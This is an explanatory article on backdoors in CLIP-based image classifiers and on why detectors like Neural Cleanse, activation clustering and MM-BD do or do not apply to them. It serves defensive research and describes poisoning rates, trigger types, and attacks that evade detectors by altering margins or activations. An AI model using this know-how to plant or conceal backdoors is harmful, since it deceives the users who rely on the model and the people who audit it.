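# Detecting backdoors in CLIP-based image classifiers: why older detectors fail and what works instead

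## How CLIP classifies images and where a backdoor can sit

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behaviour trained into the model that appears only when an image has a particular pattern or property. Researchers designed the best-known backdoor detectors for classifiers with a fixed set of classes. CLIP, an image–text model that OpenAI released in 2021, instead compares each image with whatever texts the user supplies. This mismatch only affects CLIP-based systems that return no score per class. Detectors made for CLIP and similar models have existed since 2023.

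A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it, and its target is the class or text that the attacker wants triggered images matched to. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a compromised model that labels an ordinary photograph of a ship correctly, but labels the same photograph "truck" (the target) once it carries a small patch (the trigger). Triggers can also be faint textures blended over the whole picture, geometric shapes, stickers or printed words (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026, *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*).

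The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi et al., 2023) defines it as the share of test images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target. If the target is "truck" and the model labels 950 of 1,000 triggered images "truck", the rate is 95%. Papers also report accuracy on clean images, because a competent attacker leaves it almost unchanged. An ordinary accuracy test will therefore not expose a backdoor.

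### From class scores to similarities

An ordinary image classifier uses a neural network to turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. A final layer scores each class by comparing these features with the learned weight vector for that class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Training fixes the list of classes (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*), so a model trained on ships, trucks and birds has no weight vector for a bicycle.

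CLIP has no final layer of this kind. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into embeddings, or vectors, in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, using a method called contrastive training. A batch of N pairs contains N true pairings of image and text and N² − N false ones. Each training step raises the cosine similarity of the true pairings and lowers that of the false ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it is 1 when they point the same way. Their batches had 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion false pairings per batch.

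A model trained like this can classify images without further training, which is why the result is called a zero-shot classifier. The user writes a label list, for instance "a photo of a ship", "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of a bird". The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the image, and the probability of label *i* for image *x* is

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

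where $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding of prompt *i*, and τ is a number called the temperature. Dividing by τ is the same as multiplying by a scale of 1/τ. The exponentials and the division by their sum make up the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose a photograph of a ship has similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 to the classes ship, truck and bird, and the scale is 100. The scaled scores are 30, 22 and 20. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the probability of ship is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.9996. The probability of truck is about 0.0003 and that of bird about 0.00005.

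Most of that apparent certainty comes from the scale. Without it, the same similarities would give probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the scale at 100 to keep training stable. The probabilities also depend on which texts are in the list. If the user deletes the ship prompt, the truck's probability for the same photograph rises to 0.88, although its similarity is still 0.22.

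A backdoor needs only a small shift in similarity to change the classification. If a trigger raises the truck similarity from 0.22 to 0.35 and leaves the other two unchanged, the truck's probability rises from 0.0003 to 0.993.

Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. After the label list is fixed, the prompt embeddings serve as the weight vectors that an ordinary final layer would learn, and the system can compute them once and reuse them for every image. The exact wording of the prompts affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 prompts per class added another 3.5. Two classifiers with the same encoders and class names can therefore behave differently, so examining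 the classifier in use requires its prompts as well as its weights.

### Systems built on CLIP

The oldest alternative to zero-shot classification is to discard the text encoder and train a classification head, a small final layer that maps image embeddings to a fixed set of classes. A linear probe trains only the head and keeps the image encoder frozen. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) trains both the head and the image encoder. Either way, the result has the same form as an ordinary classifier.

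Prompt tuning keeps both encoders frozen and learns the prompts. In its first version for CLIP, called CoOp, a few learned vectors replace the words "a photo of a" and are the same for every image. Zhou and colleagues found that such prompts fit the classes used in training too closely. Over eleven datasets, with 16 labelled images per class, CoOp reached 82.7% accuracy on the training classes but 63.2% on new ones, where hand-written prompts scored 74.2%. Their remedy, CoCoOp, adds a small two-layer network that reads the image embedding and produces one extra vector, which the system adds to each of the learned prompt vectors:

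$$v_m(x) = v_m + h(x)$$

Here $v_m$ is the *m*-th learned vector and $h$ is the small network. Accuracy on new classes rose to 71.7%, while accuracy on the old ones fell by about two points. The formula for the class probabilities is the same, but the prompt embeddings now depend on the image, so a change in the image can change both the image embedding and the prompt embeddings it is compared with.

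Other systems use CLIP without classifying images. An image search engine stores embeddings and returns the items closest to a query. Models that answer in sentences, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder, usually frozen, and pass its output to a language model. Liu and Zhang (2025) note in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* that the language model receives the encoder's hidden states, which can run to more than 40,000 numbers, rather than the embedding of perhaps 512 numbers that a classifier uses. This difference matters when testing such a model.

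| System | What its builder trains | What it returns for an image | Parts that can carry a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head on CLIP | Head, sometimes image encoder | One score per class | Image encoder, head |
| Zero-shot classifier | Nothing | One similarity per text in the label list | Image encoder, text encoder |
| Prompt-tuned classifier (CoCoOp) | Prompt vectors and prompt network | One similarity per class, with prompts adjusted to the image | Image encoder, text encoder, prompt vectors and network |
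| Retrieval | Nothing | An embedding or a ranked list | Image encoder, text encoder |
| Model that writes text | Connecting layer, language model | A caption or an answer | Image encoder, connecting layer, language model |

### Where a backdoor can sit

The image encoder is the most studied location for a backdoor, and a backdoor there spreads furthest because every system in the table contains the image encoder. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced five known attacks on CLIP. For four of them, they paired the compromised image encoder with a clean text encoder, and a clean image encoder with the compromised text encoder. Three of the four attacks were in the image encoder. On images from ten classes, these three had a success rate above 99.9% when the image encoder was compromised, with either text encoder. When only the text encoder was compromised, the rate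 was about 10%, the level expected by chance with ten classes.

A backdoor in the image encoder can carry over to other models that use the encoder, but it does not always. Liu and Zhang altered only the image encoder, and language models built on it then described triggered images as if they were a picture the attacker had chosen, with a success rate above 99%. But Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found that a backdoor could work in the zero-shot classifier and fail in a linear probe on the same encoder, and they did not establish why. The three attacks that Xiang and colleagues traced to the image encoder had almost no effect (0.01%) when the same compromised models were used for image–text retrieval. A clean result in one use of a CLIP model is therefore weak evidence that the model will be clean in another.

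Backdoors in the text encoder respond to a trigger in the text. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an encoder that returns the embedding of "cat" for any text containing the letter "V". An attacker has little opportunity to insert such a trigger into an image classifier whose operator writes the label list and keeps it fixed, but a search engine that accepts users' queries is fully exposed. In a test model that Xiang and colleagues built with this type of backdoor, triggered queries matched the target 99.1% of the time, while systems that used only the image encoder were almost unaffected.

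Tampering with captions differs from compromising the text encoder, though the two are easily confused. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that poisons the captions in the training data. On one large web dataset, at most 250 poisoned samples were enough to put the target among the top search results more than 80% of the time. When Xiang and colleagues reproduced the attack and swapped encoders, they found no combination in which either encoder carried the effect. But their reproduction was much weaker than the original, and even its best version put the target in the top five only 21.5% of the time. The negative finding may therefore be due as much to the weak reproduction as to the attack itself.

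The parts that a builder adds to CLIP can also carry a backdoor, even when both encoders are exactly as OpenAI released them. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for the network that adjusts prompts to each image. The paper also lists the separately trained head as a known location, though a backdoor there does not carry over to classes the head was not trained on. In models that write text, attackers have compromised the connecting layer and the language model. Backdoors in these models need not target a class. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for such models, includes backdoors that make the model refuse to answer, insert the attacker's text or replace one concept with another.

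### How little poisoned data is enough

Carlini and Terzis were the first to measure a backdoor attack on CLIP. They trained models on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned web images, in which 300 pairs, or 0.01%, carried a trigger and a caption for the target class. Zero-shot classifiers built from these models assigned about half of the triggered images to the target class, averaged over 32 models. Earlier attacks that left the labels correct had needed to poison about 1% of an ordinary classifier's training data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reported almost perfect success at the same 0.01%. They estimate on their conference poster that an attacker could control that share of a web-scale dataset for as little as $10.

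Wang and colleagues cite a poisoning rate a hundred times smaller, 0.0001%, for backdoors. But Carlini and Terzis report that rate for targeted poisoning, in which the attacker makes the model misclassify one particular image without using a trigger. Poisoning three image-caption pairs out of three million achieved this 40% of the time.

Experiments on defences mostly use far more poisoned data than the minimum. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes CLIP models fine-tuned on 500,000 image-text pairs, of which 1,500, or 0.3%, were poisoned. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5%, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy modified 10% of the images they used to fine-tune their encoder. A defence that works at those rates may not work at 0.01%. An attacker who supplies the finished model can also alter its weights directly, and the customer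 may then have no training data to inspect.

### Three levels of detection, and how to score a detector

The detection methods available to an examiner depend on what they have access to. Dataset-level detection searches the training pairs for poisoned examples, before or instead of training. It suits an organisation that trains its own CLIP model, but most users of a downloaded model never see the training data, and Wang and colleagues consider this the method's main limit. Input-level detection checks individual images as they arrive at a model already in use. It can stop an image that contains a trigger, but it reveals nothing about the model until such an image arrives.

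Model-level detection checks whether the model itself is compromised. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLIP-Inspector* that customers need this kind of detection when an outside firm delivers a finished classifier. Model-level detection often requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients (which measure how a small change in the input would change the output). A common technique is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that would act as a trigger.

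Most detectors at any of these levels produce a suspicion score, and the examiner picks a threshold above which a case counts as compromised. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen compromised case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two compromised models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.1, the compromised model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

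A detector with a high AUROC can still flag many clean pairs. Chen and colleagues report a near-perfect average AUROC of 0.9867 for their dataset-level detector, but catching every poisoned pair meant flagging 5.79% of the clean ones. In a set of one million pairs with 5,000 poisoned, that rate would discard about 57,600 harmless pairs. This may be acceptable when filtering a dataset, but a model-level detector with the same rate would reject about one clean model in seventeen.

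## What Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and MM-BD need from a model

Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and MM-BD all check each of a classifier's classes to find one that differs from the others. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD are model-level detectors, which search for images that the model assigns to each class. Activation clustering is a dataset-level detector, which examines the training images that carry each label.

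### Neural Cleanse

A backdoor makes it unusually easy to change an image so that the model assigns it to the target class. A clean model will label pictures of ships and birds "truck" only after large changes to each picture. If the model has a backdoor with "truck" as its target, adding the attacker's small patch to any picture is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests for this difference. For each class, it finds the smallest change that makes the model assign all images to that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest.

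The detector describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ and a mask *m*. The pattern gives a colour for every pixel. The mask gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image there:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here *x* is the original image, *i* and *j* give the position of a pixel, and *c* is the colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it, and 0.3 mixes in 30% of the pattern. Earlier attacks used only 0 and 1, but the values in between let the detector improve the mask in small steps.

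For a class $y_t$ that might be the target, the detector solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

where *X* is a set of clean images and $f(x')$ is the classifier's output for an image with the candidate trigger. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives $y_t$ a high probability. The term $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values, so it measures the size of the trigger in pixels. The first term pushes the images into the class and the second keeps the trigger small. The number λ sets the balance, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the trigger sent more than 99% of the clean images to $y_t$. The search follows the gradient of the loss.

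Running the search for every class gives one mask size per class. To find outliers, the detector takes the median of these sizes, then the distance of each size from that median, and then the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class *c* with mask size $s_c$ is

$$\text{anomaly index}_c = \frac{|s_c - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

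The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The detector flags a class as a target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a model with five classes has masks of size 80, 95, 100, 105 and 20. The median is 95, the distances from it are 15, 0, 5, 10 and 75, and the median distance is 10. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 14.8. The last class therefore has an index of 75 / 14.8, or about 5.1, and the detector flags it. The class with a mask of 80 has an index of only 1.0. The detector would flag the last class only if its mask were smaller than about 65, so it would miss a real target with a mask of 70.

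Wang and colleagues tested six compromised models: a digit classifier, a traffic-sign classifier and four face-recognition models. The triggers covered between 1% and 7% of the image. All six models had an anomaly index above 3, and every matching clean model had one below 2. The detector was less precise at identifying target classes. In a face-recognition model for 1,283 people, it flagged 23 harmless classes along with the real target.

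The trigger the search recovers may not look like the attacker's. When the attacker used a white square, the recovered trigger was in the same place and had roughly the same shape. In another model, the attacker's trigger was larger and covered 3,481 pixels, but the recovered mask had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the image. The smaller pattern still activated the same backdoor. A recovered trigger is therefore evidence of a backdoor, but it may be a poor guide to what to look for in incoming images.

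Neural Cleanse's running time grows with the number of classes. The face-recognition model with 1,283 classes took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all. The researchers cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the suspicious ones. They estimate that a full analysis of their largest models, with 2,622 classes, could take up to 17 days.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. In tests on 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could not detect white-square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how much of an image must change before the model assigns it to a class without a backdoor. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method detected triggers that covered 39% of the image.

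It also assumes that most classes are not targets, because the median has to represent clean classes. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoor, the anomaly index no longer identified them reliably. The search still worked, since every compromised class had a smaller mask than every clean one, and an examiner looking at the recovered patterns could have noticed this.

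A third assumption is that one trigger works on images of every class. If a trigger works only on stop signs, a search for a pattern that works on every sign may miss it. The researchers propose searching separately for each pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the running time by the number of classes.

The formula also limits the kinds of trigger Neural Cleanse can represent. Bai and colleagues describe the method as assuming a patch, but the mask also allows a faint pattern over the whole image. The size penalty works against such a pattern. One mixed in at 20% over a 32 by 32 image has a mask size of about 205, more than a solid 14 by 14 square, although the search may find a smaller pattern that works equally well. The formula cannot represent a trigger that bends the image or one that differs from image to image.

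### Activation clustering

Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) considers an organisation that trains its own classifier on data from untrusted sources. The attacker can add examples with false labels but cannot interfere with training.

In one activation clustering experiment, the attacker added a picture of a sticky note to photographs of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. After training, the network assigned real speed-limit signs and altered stop signs to the same class. It used the features of a speed-limit sign to classify the real signs, but the features of a stop sign together with the note to classify the altered ones. This difference should be visible in the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers the network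 computes just before the class scores.

Activation clustering first trains the network on all the data, including any poisoned examples. It then runs every training example through the network, records the last hidden layer's activations and groups them by label. Within each group, it reduces the activations to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, because distances between points are less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates. Finally, it uses *k*-means to divide each group into two clusters. *K*-means always produces the number of clusters the user asks for, so it splits clean classes in two as well, and a further test is needed to determine whether either cluster is poisoned.

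Chen and colleagues proposed three such tests:

- **Reclassification.** Remove one cluster, train a new model on the rest, and use it to classify the removed examples. Divide the number that receive their original label by the number that go to the most common other class. A result below 1 indicates poison.
- **Relative size.** Poisoned examples should form a small cluster, while a clean class should split more evenly. A defender who expects at most 15% of a class to be poisoned would flag any cluster with 15% of the examples or fewer.
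- **Silhouette score.** This score measures how well two clusters fit the data, by comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other. A score above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 suggests that the smaller cluster is poisoned.

Suppose the suspicious cluster contains 500 images labelled "truck", and the new model assigns 5 of them to "truck" and 450 to "ship". The ratio is 5 / 450, or about 0.01. The images are almost certainly ships with a trigger added, so the reclassification test also shows which class the attacker started from.

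It was also the most reliable of the three tests. In the ten classes that Chen and colleagues compared, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The other two tests take less computation because they need no second model, but they separated poisoned classes from clean ones less clearly. Some clean classes split 70 to 30, and two poisoned classes had silhouette scores of 0.10 and 0.09, no higher than those of some clean classes.

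Activation clustering needs a model's hidden activations and the labelled training data, including the poisoned examples. It does not need trusted data, which earlier defences had required in large amounts. It also does not use the model's confidence vector (the probabilities it gives to all the classes), although people often list it with detectors that do. These probabilities would be of little help, because a well-trained network gives "speed limit" a probability close to 1 both for real speed limit signs and for the altered stop signs.

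On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%, so most of the useful information came from the network. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. The method also worked when a class contained varied images. When the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s, the clusters still separated poisoned from clean images rather than one digit from another.

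Their explanation is that the network must still distinguish the source class from the target class when there is no trigger, so it keeps the two apart internally. It would not need to separate 7s from 8s if both had the same label. The method depends on this separation, and attackers have since tried to remove it. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, Adaptive-patch, which varies its patches so that the activations of triggered and clean images stay close together. The original experiments also tested only large amounts of poison, at least 10% of the target class.

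### MM-BD

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) does not assume that a trigger is small, and it needs neither clean images nor training data. It measures how strongly any possible input could make the model favour a class. It uses the margin, which is the class's logit (its score before the softmax) minus the highest logit among the other classes. If an image gives "truck" a logit of 12, "ship" 4 and "bird" 3, the margin for "truck" is 8.

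For each class *c*, the detector finds the largest margin that any input can produce:

$$r_c = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \Big[\, g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \,\Big]$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class *c*, and $\mathcal{X}$ contains every image with permitted pixel values. The search starts from random pixels, changes them step by step to increase the margin, and moves any out-of-range values back into the permitted range. Because a search can get stuck at a local peak, Wang and colleagues repeated it from 30 random starts and kept the largest margin. The resulting image need not look like a truck or contain the attacker's trigger.

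Using logits matters because the softmax compresses large differences between them. In a model with ten classes, logit margins of 10 and 20 both give probabilities above 0.999.

The detector then tests whether the largest of these values, $r_{\max}$, is too large to be chance. It sets $r_{\max}$ aside and fits a probability distribution to the values of the remaining classes. The paper uses a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers. If $H_0(r_{\max})$ is the share of that distribution below $r_{\max}$, and *K* is the number of classes, the *p*-value is

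$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The detector flags the model as compromised if *p* is below 0.05, and the class with the largest margin is the suspected target. The exponent is needed because the detector tests the largest of many values, which is often high by chance. For example, if 99% of the fitted distribution lies below $r_{\max}$ in a model with ten classes, *p* is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086, and the model passes. If 99.9% lies below it, *p* is about 0.009 and the detector flags the model.

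Wang and colleagues attribute the large margin to overfitting. Ordinary trucks differ in colour, shape and viewing angle, while the trigger is the same in every poisoned image. The network therefore learns an unusually strong response to the trigger, which raises the target class's score and lowers the scores of the other classes.

They support this with a calculation for a linear model, in which the logit of class *c* is the product $w_c^\top x$ of a weight vector and the image. Suppose the model classifies every training image, including the poisoned ones, with a margin of at least τ. Take a clean image $x_s$ of class *s* and a trigger *v* that moves it to the target *t*. Then

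$$w_s^\top x_s - w_t^\top x_s \geq \tau \quad\text{and}\quad w_t^\top (x_s + v) - w_s^\top (x_s + v) \geq \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $x_s$ and leaves

$$w_t^\top v - w_s^\top v \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger alone must contribute at least 2τ, because it has to cancel the image's margin for its true class and then create one for the target class. For ordinary images, the guaranteed margin is only τ. This argument does not hold exactly for deep networks, so the evidence there is experimental.

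The main experiments covered four image datasets, with up to 30 compromised models for each attack. A detection counted as correct only if the detector also identified the target class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MM-BD detected between 77% and 100% of the compromised models, depending on the attack. Neural Cleanse detected 93% to 97% of the models whose trigger was a patch of random noise, but only 33% to 37% of those whose trigger was a faintly blended patch. It also flagged 43% of the clean models, compared with 13% for MM-BD. MM-BD was also faster, taking 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

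A false-alarm rate of 13% is well above the 5% expected at a threshold of 0.05. With ten classes, the detector has only nine values from which to estimate what is normal. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it flagged none of the 30 clean models.

Like Neural Cleanse, MM-BD needs most classes to be clean, so its standard test does not work if every class is a target. A training set with far more images of one class than of the others can produce an abnormally large margin without any attack. An attacker who controls training can also reduce the target's margin. Wang and colleagues did this while raising the other classes' margins. Their backdoor succeeded 96% of the time, and the detector gave a *p*-value of 0.34, far too high to trigger an alarm. Training took almost 11 hours per pass through the data, but that is a small obstacle for an attacker who sells or publishes finished models.

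### How far the original results hold up

Later tests on ordinary classifiers found both model-level detectors, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, less reliable than their original papers had. In the largest comparison, Yu and colleagues tested them on 232 clean models and 1,350 models compromised by many kinds of attack. MM-BD caught 35% of the compromised models and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean ones. The paper gives overall rates of 47% and 15% for Neural Cleanse, but its results for the separate datasets imply a detection rate of about 56%. Neural Cleanse did well on simple patches and poorly on more complex triggers, as one would expect from its formula.

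The poor result for MM-BD is harder to explain. The method makes no assumption about the trigger, and a low poisoning rate cannot be the main cause because most of the models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned. Detection rates varied widely with the network's architecture. With patch triggers on CIFAR-10, MM-BD caught 87.5% of the backdoored models with one architecture and 6.25% with another. In a separate test, it wrongly flagged 19 of 20 clean models with a third architecture.

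Yu and colleagues introduced a competing detector, HTell, which feeds random vectors directly into a classifier's final layer and checks whether one class receives too much of the probability. HTell caught 99% of the same compromised models and flagged 2% of the clean ones. They calibrated it on 85 clean and 485 compromised models, which someone examining a single suspicious model would not have. But they also tuned the older detectors' thresholds on similar data, so calibration alone does not explain HTell's better results.

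In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), two of whom helped design MM-BD, also describe how it fails. A class can stand out for harmless reasons, such as images with very distinctive features, and this may cause a false alarm or hide the real target by making the target's value look normal. A trigger can also be too weak to stand out, especially if the attacker poisons as little data as possible.

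They tested the second problem with the lowest poisoning rates at which each attack still worked. On CIFAR-10, with a patch trigger in 0.1% of the training images, MM-BD identified the correct target in 82% of trials and Neural Cleanse in 90%. When the trigger worked only on images of one source class, MM-BD's rate fell to 66%. Neither detector ever caught Bpp, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. Neural Cleanse also raised false alarms in 28% of trials on clean CIFAR-10 models and in 90% on clean models trained on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet.

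An improved version of MM-BD penalises inputs that resemble the ordinary features of the class under test. A clean class then loses most of its margin, while a backdoor's target class keeps the part that comes from the trigger. This change raised MM-BD's detection rate for patches that affect one source class from 66% to 96%, and cut false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 models from 14% to 4% of trials. But the improved version needs about ten clean images per class, whereas one of the original's main advantages is that it needs none.

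### The requirements side by side

All three detectors need a closed class list, a fixed set of classes that the examiner can check one by one. The two model-level detectors, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, can find a backdoor's target only if it is on that list. Feng and colleagues showed this with an image encoder (not CLIP) whose backdoor targeted the digit one. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and ran Neural Cleanse on each. The digit classifier had an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the threshold. The classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs had no class for that digit, and their indices of 1.23 and 1.49 were below the threshold.

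Neural Cleanse and MM-BD also need a differentiable score for each class, one that lets the examiner calculate how the score changes with every pixel. In practice, this requires white-box access. A service that returns only the winning class does not provide such a score, and neither does an encoder that returns only an embedding. Activation clustering needs internal access too, but only to read activations.

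A detector can run on a model that meets these requirements, but the detector's assumptions may still be false for that model. Jindal and colleagues argue that this happens in CLIP with compromised prompts, where the trigger shifts the text embeddings and leaves the image embedding largely unchanged.

| Requirement | Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed class list | Yes, for one trigger search per class | Yes, to group the training data | Yes, for one margin search per class |
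| Differentiable score per class | Yes | No | Yes, before the softmax |
| Clean images | Yes | No | No |
| Labelled training data | No, if other clean images are available | Yes, including any poisoned examples | No |
| Hidden activations | No | Yes, from the last hidden layer | No |

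## Which CLIP classifiers meet those needs

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD can run on any CLIP classifier with a fixed label list, as long as the examiner has the classifier's weights. Several papers on CLIP backdoors argue that they can't, because CLIP matches images with texts and has no set of classes. This argument holds for systems that return only an embedding or write free sentences. Activation clustering can run on fewer systems because it needs training images sorted by class, which most CLIP systems don't have.

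The table shows which detectors can run on what a CLIP system provides. "Runs" means only that the detector can produce a result, which may be unreliable.

| What the examiner has | Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from a trained head, with weights | Runs: one differentiable score per class | Runs if the examiner has the head's labelled training images | Runs: the head gives scores before the softmax |
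| Similarities over a fixed label list, with weights | Runs: each text acts as a class | Does not run: CLIP's training images have captions, not class labels | Runs, but the wording of the labels limits each margin |
| Similarities with prompts adjusted to the image (CoCoOp), with weights | Runs: gradients also pass through the prompt network | Runs only with the images used for tuning, including any triggered ones | Runs, but the limits on the margins change with the image |
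| An embedding alone | Does not run: no classes to search | Does not run: no labels to group the embeddings by | Does not run: no class scores to compare |
| Only the best-matching text, without weights | Does not run: no gradients | Does not run: no activations | Does not run: no scores or gradients |
| Free sentences | Does not run: no closed list of targets | Does not run: the training texts do not sort images into classes | Does not run: no closed list of targets |

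A trained head is the simplest case, since researchers designed all three detectors for classifiers of this form. But activation clustering examines only the images used to train the head. If the backdoor came with a downloaded image encoder, those images may all be clean, and the method will miss the backdoor.

### The scores behind a text output

Feng and colleagues argue that existing detectors cannot check a zero-shot model because there is "no classifier to scan" and there are no labels for a detector like Neural Cleanse to go through.

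But the text that such a model returns is only the label with the highest similarity, and the similarities themselves can serve as class scores. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, compare them to the logits of an ordinary classifier. The score of label *i* before the softmax is

$$g_i(x) = \frac{u(x)^\top t_i}{\tau}$$

where $u(x)$ is the image embedding and $t_i$ the text embedding, both scaled to length 1. In a zero-shot classifier, $t_i$ is a constant, because the label list stays the same during the search. Only $u(x)$ depends on the pixels, and an examiner with the weights can calculate its gradient as in any other neural network. Text is made of separate words, which no search can alter in small steps, but this is no obstacle because neither detector alters the text.

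To run Neural Cleanse on a classifier for ships, trucks and birds, the examiner encodes the three prompts once and stores the results. To search for a trigger that targets "truck", the examiner adds a candidate trigger to a batch of clean images, encodes them and computes each image's similarity to the three prompts. The search then continues as in an ordinary classifier. MM-BD can compute its margins from the same three similarities.

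Jindal and colleagues ran an adapted version of Neural Cleanse on 50 prompt-tuned CLIP models without changing the models' architecture. It did badly in their tests, but they were able to run it. Their own detector, CLIP-Inspector, maximises a gap between cosine similarities that closely resembles MM-BD's margin.

Feng and colleagues' objection does hold for an encoder whose future use is unknown. They designed their detector, DECREE, for that situation, and it needs no labels.

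### Could the target be any text at all?

Zhu, Ning and colleagues object in *SEER* (2024) that the examiner does not know the target text, which an attacker can choose from infinitely many. They concede that in image classification an examiner can try every class label, so the objection mainly concerns tasks such as captioning. But three of the five settings in which they tested their own detector were classification tasks, with 37, 43 and 1,000 class texts. They left Neural Cleanse out of the comparison because they assumed the examiner would not know the labels, and because of its running time.

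They put that time at over 10 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, or about 36 seconds per class. At the same rate, the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary of words and word fragments would take about 20 days. Most label lists are far shorter. For example, a list of 43 traffic signs would take about 26 minutes.

The rate varies widely between systems. Jindal and colleagues needed six hours for 50 classes, or about seven minutes per class. Their models adjust the prompts to each image, so the text encoder has to process every prompt again for each one. Six hours is still acceptable for a check done once, before a model goes into use. MM-BD would take less time. On ordinary TinyImageNet classifiers, Wang and colleagues measured about eight minutes per model, compared with three hours for Neural Cleanse.

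A search would take too long when the target may be any phrase. CLIP's vocabulary allows about 2.4 billion ordered pairs of entries, and testing them all at 36 seconds each would take more than 2,700 years.

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further, stating that CLIP's open vocabulary "fundamentally invalidates" trying every label. Yet its method perturbs the images and picks as the target whichever of a finite set of class prompts gains the most predictions. Once someone fixes the label list, a zero-shot CLIP classifier can choose only from those labels, like any other classifier.

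### Systems that do not supply class scores

An image encoder that returns only embeddings has no classes for the older detectors to compare, but the examiner can add some. Feng and colleagues did so by training heads on their encoder, which took 15 to 60 minutes per head and required labelled images. Pairing CLIP's image encoder with its text encoder and a list of labels is easier and takes no training. Either way, the detector tests only the classes the examiner chose, which may not include the attacker's target.

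A hosted service may return only the best-matching text. The restricted access then makes it hard to check, and it would be just as hard to check if it returned class numbers instead. If the provider shares the weights and the label list, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD can run.

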